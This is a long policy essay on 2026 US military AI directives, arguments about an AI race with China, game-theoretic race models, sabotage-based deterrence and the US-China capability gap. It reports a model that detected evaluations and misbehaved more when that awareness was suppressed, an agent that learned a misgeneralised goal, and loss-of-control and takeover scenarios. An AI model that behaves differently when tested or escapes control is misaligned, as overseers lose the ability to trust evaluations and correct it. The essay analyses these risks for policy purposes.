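The premise that delay does more harm than imperfection has respectable precedents. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar, preferred to give the forces the third-best equipment because the second best would come too late and the best would never come. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which one side argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. But inadequate testing has also caused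 failures in war. American submarines began fighting in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had hardly tested with live warheads. It ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the Navy took until the autumn of 1943 to correct its faults.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) points out that Hegseth did not define alignment. The lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines it as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values" in their behaviour and outputs. A chatbot with a preachy tone is imperfectly aligned by that definition, but few people would hold back a useful tool for that reason. *Off Target* uses the word more narrowly, for whether a system pursues its intended objectives. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong thing is imperfectly aligned in this sense, and it should not be rushed into use.

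They called the strategy's urgency appropriate, but argued that misalignment is worse for an army than ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to fail to stop an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through the program's rules, but they cannot read a neural network that way. A misaligned system may also pass its tests. In one experiment an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. Watson-Watt's radar operators could learn the faults of their third-best sets and allow for them, which is much harder when a fault stays hidden until conditions change.

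Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of test awareness more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, and it misbehaved more when researchers suppressed that awareness. An official who accepts "imperfect" alignment may therefore not know how badly a model would behave outside a test.

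Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the system. Suppose a three-month test lowers the chance of a serious failure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If a program that drafts routine reports brings 1 unit of benefit a month, waiting for the test loses 3 units. If a serious failure would do 10 units of harm, the test prevents only 0.8 units on average, and the Pentagon should skip it. A program that selects targets might bring 5 units a month, so waiting would lose 15. But if a serious failure would do 500 units of harm, the test would prevent 40 on average and be worth the delay. Hegseth's sentence does not distinguish between the two cases.

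He also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". If the chance of war with a major power is 5 per cent a year, the chance of such a war starting during a three-month test is a little over 1 per cent. An officer who assumes that the war has already begun will therefore greatly overestimate the harm of delaying a tool to test it, unless the tool is for an operation already under way.

The practical instructions add to the pressure by requiring suppliers to make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves less than a month to test each one. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to testing and certification, among other things, which could mean speeding up tests or getting rid of them. His speech has the same ambiguity. Air University's *War Department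 SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that such barriers now count as "operational risks".

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. The criticism is right about reliability, which Hegseth did not name as a measure. But he did ask for figures on "mission impact", which is a kind of performance, as well as on deployment speed and usage.

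He also ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which prevents suppliers from imposing their own limits. The law forbids attacks on civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate for a program that recognises targets, so lawfulness is a weak standard for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy never mentions ethical use. The Action Plan had asked the Pentagon to keep refining its guidance on responsible AI, whereas Hegseth put the phrase in quotation marks and promised "hard-nosed realism". But Defense One also found considerable continuity with the Biden administration, whose 2023 strategy had pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models too.

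### Two orders in June 2026

In June Trump signed two orders three days apart and gave different arguments in each. The first, signed on 2 June, was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new security concerns, and most of his measures are defensive. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems. The Treasury was to set up a clearing house where AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and distribute the repairs. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get help with security tools, including access to the strongest models where appropriate.

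Trump mentioned "global AI dominance", but nearly all of these measures would be worth taking whoever leads in AI, because repairing a hospital's software makes the hospital safer regardless. The order also lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement, so the government cannot use it to delay a model that turns out to be dangerous.

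NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, is about advantage, and its threat premise takes up one sentence. Trump wrote that while earlier administrations slowed American adoption, competitors kept developing and deploying AI and autonomous technologies, using them "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" or civil liberties. He named no country, system or incident in the public text, but he ordered a classified annex within 90 days and told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI.

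The sentence combines two complaints about rivals, that they field autonomous systems faster and that they do so carelessly. Greater speed may give rivals an advantage. But if they are careless, some of the systems will strike the wrong targets or break down, which endangers anyone nearby without obviously helping the owner. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and kept commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. He did not conclude that American forces must be equally careless, or that only autonomous weapons can stop autonomous weapons.

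The aim of NSPM-11 is overmatch, a military advantage so large that an opponent cannot compete on equal terms. Trump wrote that AI can help ensure that the United States *continues* to have it, so he was not claiming that American defences are inadequate today. He also promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which requires every rival to stay behind permanently.

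The most concrete danger in the memorandum comes from American companies. Agencies must ensure that no supplier or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces rely on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. Trump issued these rules after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. The former officials interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* believed the dispute had led to the rules.

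A sound defensive argument supports the rule on disabling systems. A commander whose planning software stops in the middle of an operation is in trouble regardless of what China has built, and hackers could exploit a remote off switch. The drawback is that a company must get approval before making a material change to a fielded model, even if it discovers a dangerous fault, and may not switch the model off on its own judgment. The government therefore needs people who can judge such faults quickly. Trump ordered faster hiring and a reserve of outside AI experts, which would help if they joined.

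The memorandum has no counterpart to Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment. Trump required AI systems to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment in the narrower sense that CNAS uses. He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. On paper, the president asked for qualities that his secretary of war had been willing to accept in imperfect form five months earlier. The word "designed" leaves some room for shortfalls, since engineers can aim for control and not achieve it.

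### What NSPM-11 revoked

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". Trump did not name the accompanying Framework, but the phrase very likely covers it, because the Biden White House had issued it to carry out NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the rules agencies had written for themselves, because another clause directs them to update their guidance later.

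| Subject | NSM-25 and its Framework | NSPM-11, public text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, several with detailed conditions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Nuclear decisions | AI may not remove the human "in the loop" | No rule |
| High-impact uses | Required safeguards; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Testing of all systems; a new governance policy due within 90 days |
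| Testing of companies' models | Voluntary, through a civilian institute | Test methods from the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the intelligence director |
| Waivers | Excuse an agency from safeguards | Let an agency keep a supplier that breaks the rules |

The loss of the nuclear rule is the most striking change. The public text contains no substitute, although the classified annex may. Removing the rule does not authorise anyone to automate a launch decision. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal.

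The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the change by accusing Biden's NSM-25 of "ideological mandates" and of fostering dependence on single suppliers, but gives no examples of either. It also records that in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. The agreements might have come sooner under other rules, but NSM-25 evidently did not prevent them or tie the armed forces to one supplier.

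### Speed and assurance as joint requirements

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, both former officials, gave NSPM-11 a partly favourable reading in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the government depends on companies' models that it did not design and cannot replicate, so he argues that it has to use its contracts to make sure those systems are trustworthy. He thinks the government needs both speed and safeguards, because a system is useless in a crisis if nobody trusts it or if it arrives after the crisis is over. He expects the government to set up independent evaluations, standard test methods and a dedicated test range to check the systems.

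Nguyen goes too far when he calls the memorandum "neither deregulation nor acceleration", since Trump wrote that his administration "will accelerate" the development and use of AI for national security. The timetable also counts against treating the two requirements as equal. The old safeguards ended on 5 June, but the new governance policy was not due until 3 September. The review of test methods was due on 3 October, as were the procurement changes meant to bring in new models faster. Meanwhile, agencies were to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

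Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "more continuity than change" in Trump's. He is right about the chain of command, since both presidents held commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. But the specific limits changed more than he suggests; the nuclear rule, for example, is missing. Jack Shanahan, the general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break and that the memorandum emphasises the right things about testing. He added that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

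In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants certification before the government awards a contract. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

The main case against the memorandum came from the privacy group EPIC. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that Trump told agencies to respect civil liberties without telling them how, and did not replace Biden's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. EPIC also noted that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American *citizens*, although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. The criticism of the missing lists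 is fair to the memorandum itself, but it leaves out the governance policy that Trump ordered. That policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI, so how much protection returns depends on what officials consider appropriate.

Accountability under the memorandum works only if the people carrying it out respect the institutions that check them, and Horowitz questioned whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Nguyen sympathized with the approach but thought Trump had left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which uses of AI are lawful. He wants Congress to settle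 this by writing the main provisions into law, along with money for independent evaluation. Without such a law, a later president could discard NSPM-11, as Trump discarded NSM-25.

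## The case that racing makes the racing country less safe

Trump's 2026 orders aim at a lead that no rival can contest, on the assumption that such a lead makes a country safe. Critics answer that trying to gain it can make the country less safe, because the rival will react and people in a hurry take fewer precautions. They dispute the remedy premise and the cost premise. They do not assume that China is harmless, and several accept that a rival with far better AI would be a grave threat.

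### The security dilemma

The idea is older than AI. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. No world government can hold states to their promises, so each has to guess what its neighbours' weapons are for. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on Jervis's article, describes how this can spiral until states that want only to be safe are competing and even fighting.

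The United States went through such a spiral with multiple warheads. In 1970 it began deploying missiles that each carried three warheads for separate targets, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying bigger missiles with more warheads each, and American planners came to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

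According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Guns fixed to a cliff protect a harbour but cannot be used to invade another country, so a neighbour has little reason to respond. AI is much harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software can help to repair the software or to attack it, and a foreign observer cannot see which use its owner intends.

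The security dilemma is worse when a country seeks a lead in AI than when it puts AI to use. A program that repairs hospital software threatens nobody, but NSPM-11 promises a permanent advantage over every adversary, which would put all of them at a disadvantage whatever Washington intends to do with it.

Jervis's argument concerns states that want security. Restraint will not calm a government that wants its neighbour's territory, and arming may be the only way to deter it. Policymakers often can't tell which kind of rival they face.

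### When caution costs time

A race can also be dangerous without any hostile act by the rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who can get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions.

In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

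A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

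*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and two bitter enemies (*e* = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two enemies halve their enmity, *s* reaches 1 and the danger disappears.

Knowledge of a rival's capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The stronger team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

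In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas Sullivan argued in 2024 that they help agencies adopt AI faster. Armstrong and his colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. The model's most important limitation is that it assumes every team races, so it can help predict how carefully racers will behave but not whether a country should race. For the same reason, its result about knowledge is a poor objection to spying on foreign AI projects, since the most useful thing a spy could report is that the rival is not racing.

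### A worked game

A simple game adds the choice to hold back. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to build a very powerful AI. Winning is worth 50 and losing to the rival is worth −50. If either country loses control of its AI, both get −500. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that races alone wins unless it loses control of its AI. If both race and neither loses control, the United States wins 60 per cent of the time.

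In the first version, the chance of losing control is 5 per cent when one country races and 10 per cent when both do. The American results are:

- racing alone: 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × (−500) = 22.5
- holding back while China races: 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × (−500) = −72.5
- racing when China races too: 0.90 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50)) + 0.10 × (−500) = −41

China's result when both race is 0.90 × (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−50)) + 0.10 × (−500) = −59. The table gives the results for this version and for one with risks of 10 and 15 per cent.

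| Who races | Risks of 5% and 10% | Risks of 10% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | US 0, China 0 | US 0, China 0 |
| US only | US 22.5, China −72.5 | US −5, China −95 |
| China only | US −72.5, China 22.5 | US −95, China −5 |
| Both | US −41, China −59 | US −66.5, China −83.5 |

With the lower risks, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing yields 22.5 instead of 0, and if China races, racing yields −41 instead of −72.5. The same is true for China, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

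With the higher risks, the United States should hold back if China does, because a payoff of 0 is better than −5, but race if China races, because −66.5 is better than −95. China faces the same choice. This is an assurance game, like the one that fits pledges about nuclear launch. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once a country racing alone has about a 9 per cent chance of losing control, because the expected gain from winning no longer exceeds the expected loss.

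Even then, with risks of 10 and 15 per cent, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that China will too. If it saw defeat as worse, valuing it at −200, it would need to be about 96 per cent sure.

At still higher risks, the United States does better by staying out of the race whatever China does. If a two-sided race had a 25 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, compared with 10 per cent if only one country raced, the United States would get −117.5 by joining China's race and −95 by staying out, even though it would probably lose to China by staying out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

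Nobody knows the probabilities, but two officials who agree about China can reasonably want opposite policies if one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 10.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against racing to build superintelligence from two assumptions held by those who favor it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman did not defend either assumption, but argued that anyone who accepts both should expect three dangers.

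- **War.** If superintelligence could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. They would hold off only if they did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win themselves. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and rivals who expect to win must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.
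- **Loss of control.** An AI that can defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep pace, and fast improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's voters, courts and soldiers as their country had over its rivals. An American victory might then end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

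Espionage makes the project even harder to justify. Rivals who can steal the results keep up with little effort, and rivals who can't have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They added that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because both sides have so much to gain from it.

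That last step depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The payoffs for when only one state races seem to be the wrong way round, because as printed they make restraint the better choice even against a rival who races. With those two entries swapped, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will do so. In the worked game above, the threshold was 85 per cent. The threshold depends on how much a state loses by trusting a rival who cheats, compared with what it loses by racing against a rival who would have held back. Verification could be quite crude with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, but would have to be good with those in the worked game.

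The argument also does not apply to every kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman accepted that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that building it first would then give no decisive advantage. Their critique therefore applies to the China commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI programme only if AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. They also wrote that a country can pursue a general technological advantage, as the United States has long done, without racing to superintelligence.

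### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, but it relied on threats, whereas Katzke and Futerman relied on trust. None of the three is a natural opponent of AI competition, although Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

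They still favoured AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories. Schmidt could therefore support fielding AI, as his commission did, while opposing a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

Their main fear is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI. Suppose one AI researcher works 100 times as fast as a person, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if research sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control, and that governments might start one anyway if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this willingness with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The 5 per cent risk in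 the worked game is nearly 17,000 times that limit.

A rival has reason to stop such a project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong, because its survival is at stake either way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. spies find out what the project is doing;
2. insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges;
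3. open cyber attacks disable cooling systems or power plants;
4. missiles hit the data centres;
5. the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that burying the data centres would not help much. Construction would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what goes on inside.

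They somewhat exaggerated the proposal they were attacking. They wrote that the China commission had suggested a project to build superintelligence and gain a "strategic monopoly", and pictured it in a desert compound. The commission called for AGI, and its recommendation doesn't mention a monopoly or a compound. But their objection still applies to any project that a rival believes is a bid for a monopoly.

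*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising but raises three difficulties. Threats of sabotage could lead to war. They would probably slow AI down without stopping it for good. And if the projects became very resistant to hacking, the only threat left would be missiles, which would make the stand-off dangerously unstable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a critique cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), set out changes MAIM would need to work as deterrence.

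One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it must act before the dangerous system exists, relying on spies' reports about what a data centre is training. Suppose Beijing would strike if it thought an American project was within a year of superintelligence, and its analysts are wrong one time in five. An ordinary commercial model could then prompt a missile strike on Virginia. Washington might also cross Beijing's line by accident if it did not know where that line was.

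*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Sabotage during such a crisis would be especially hard to distinguish from the start of an invasion.

### Whether a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to the critics in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with a two-year lead has time to slow down and deal with safety problems, while one with a two-month lead does not. On this view, a race is dangerous mainly when it is close, so the careful country should get well ahead.

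The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports him. When the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 causes a disaster 80 per cent of the time, while a leader with an advantage of 1 never does. Critics who cite the model as evidence of a race to the bottom should also accept this result.

But a lead makes a country safer only if it uses the lead to slow down. The leader in the model does so automatically, since it gains nothing by going faster. A government that seeks dominance, which is the Action Plan's goal, has no obvious point at which to slow down.

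Katzke and Futerman argue that the less a rival believes it can still win, the more reason it has to sabotage the leader. A lead long enough for careful safety work may therefore be too long for the rival to tolerate. Aschenbrenner's argument works best if the rival underestimates the lead, or cannot do much about it.

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing the rival down. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, by the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid wasting it. Export controls on chips can preserve that lead without any American company taking more risks. But the security dilemma remains, because China may see the controls as an attack on its future. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing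 would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

### Verification, and a rival that races anyway

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. The 2021 commission made much the same objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

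Katzke and Futerman answer with research on arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but a government will not let them see so much that they learn its other secrets. Agreements are therefore easiest when inspectors can tell the forbidden item from civilian goods, and when the item is not widely used across the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see.

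But companies also build enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers. A satellite can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether the chips inside are serving those customers or training a successor model. Katzke and Futerman admitted that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Inspectors would then need access to the chips or the staff, which again raises the problem of secrets.

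Hendrycks and colleagues say that a treaty would be ineffective for lack of verification, yet MAIM, their system of deterrence, depends on states finding out what their rivals are building. If spies can tell when a project has become dangerous enough to sabotage, they can probably also tell when someone is breaking a treaty. A better objection to a treaty is that detecting a violation does not stop it, whereas MAIM at least includes sabotage as a response.

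The last objection to this case is that China may race whatever the United States does. The Institute for Law & AI describes the reasoning that followed DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Since China can match American models, the reasoning went, America must race harder, because it cannot win without racing and losing would be disastrous. But if China has nearly caught up, that weakens the argument for racing harder, because a close race is the most dangerous kind and further effort may bring only a short lead.

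Even so, Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that supports the reply. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance and loss of control are equally bad, a government that cares only about national survival will build superintelligence. In both versions of the worked game, the United States should also race if China is certain to. The argument for restraint is strongest when China's choice depends on America's, or when a second racer adds a great deal of risk.

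### The dispute over pacing in late 2026

In September 2026 a version of this argument came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

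Amodei proposed legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he named five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training or release. Anthropic already applied a 14-day wait to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), and had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

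Amodei still accepts much of the case for leading. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Bauschard sees a contradiction in this position, because it is not obvious that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep everything else aside. Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, which is why he favors slowing down.

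David Sacks, who co-wrote the Action Plan and by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council, had opposed Amodei's approach from the start. In September he told the labs to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, not a system of government approval, to keep the companies in check. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

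Sacks's advice has the same problem that the race models describe, because a lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. American companies can escape this problem in a way rival states can't, because a single government can bind them all at once. Liability helps with ordinary harms, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will take more care to avoid them. It works poorly for catastrophes, because there might be nobody left to sue after a large enough disaster, and no company can pay more than it owns.

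In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of small custom models cannot. Some versions of the law do have this problem. If compliance cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close.

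Congress could avoid most of that problem by applying the law only to the most capable models, and Amodei did call his proposal *frontier* AI legislation. But the narrower law would not cover smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, particularly the ones anyone can download and modify.

The charge of self-interest also does not settle whether the rules would reduce the danger. Karpf (2026) made the charge more precisely in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September. He agreed that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's November proposal partly meets this objection, because it would give the government the power to block a model.

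Other critics worry that a slowdown would help China, a complaint Leavy (2026) makes in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and China does not slow down. Three 90-day waits would use up the lead if each delayed the next model by the full 90 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. And if Chinese companies get much of their progress by copying American models, as the House Homeland Security Committee found, delaying American models would slow China down as well.

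## Whether the evidence shows the rival threat the documents describe

How much time the United States can take for caution depends on how close China is and what it intends. What Chinese AI can do, what the Chinese government wants from it and what the armed forces have put into service are separate questions, though American officials often write about them as a single threat. There is plenty of public evidence about what the models can do, much less about the government's intentions, and less still about what the armed forces use.

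### How far behind Chinese models are

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI wrote that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes the forecast and the commissioners' view that China was already an AI peer in many areas. Just over halfway through that decade, Chinese models are close behind American ones but have not overtaken them.

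In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

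The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93, because the count rises daily until a better open model comes out. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October, before releasing the weights, another index from the company that measured the gap ranked it second in the world, behind Claude Opus 5.5. So the same model could be second best, two months behind or three months behind, depending on the index and the date.

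Other measures give wider gaps. On the general index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared closed American models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide, though there were only eight.

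Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States. They leave out any Chinese models whose weights are secret and any models American labs have not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The gap has not closed steadily either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, the think tank Eric Schmidt set up after his commission closed, uses Epoch's index to compare the two countries. China's best model was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and about 9 behind in November 2025. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. An unnamed American executive told a House committee in 2025 that China was three months behind, according to Tech Policy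 Press. Raschka's figure for December 2026 is also three months. An executive's guess and a benchmark lag are different kinds of evidence, but neither suggests that China is about to pass the United States.

The American lead is much larger in computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Computing power limits how many copies of a model can work at once, which benchmarks of answer quality don't measure. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents to do research or plan operations would run into the same shortage.

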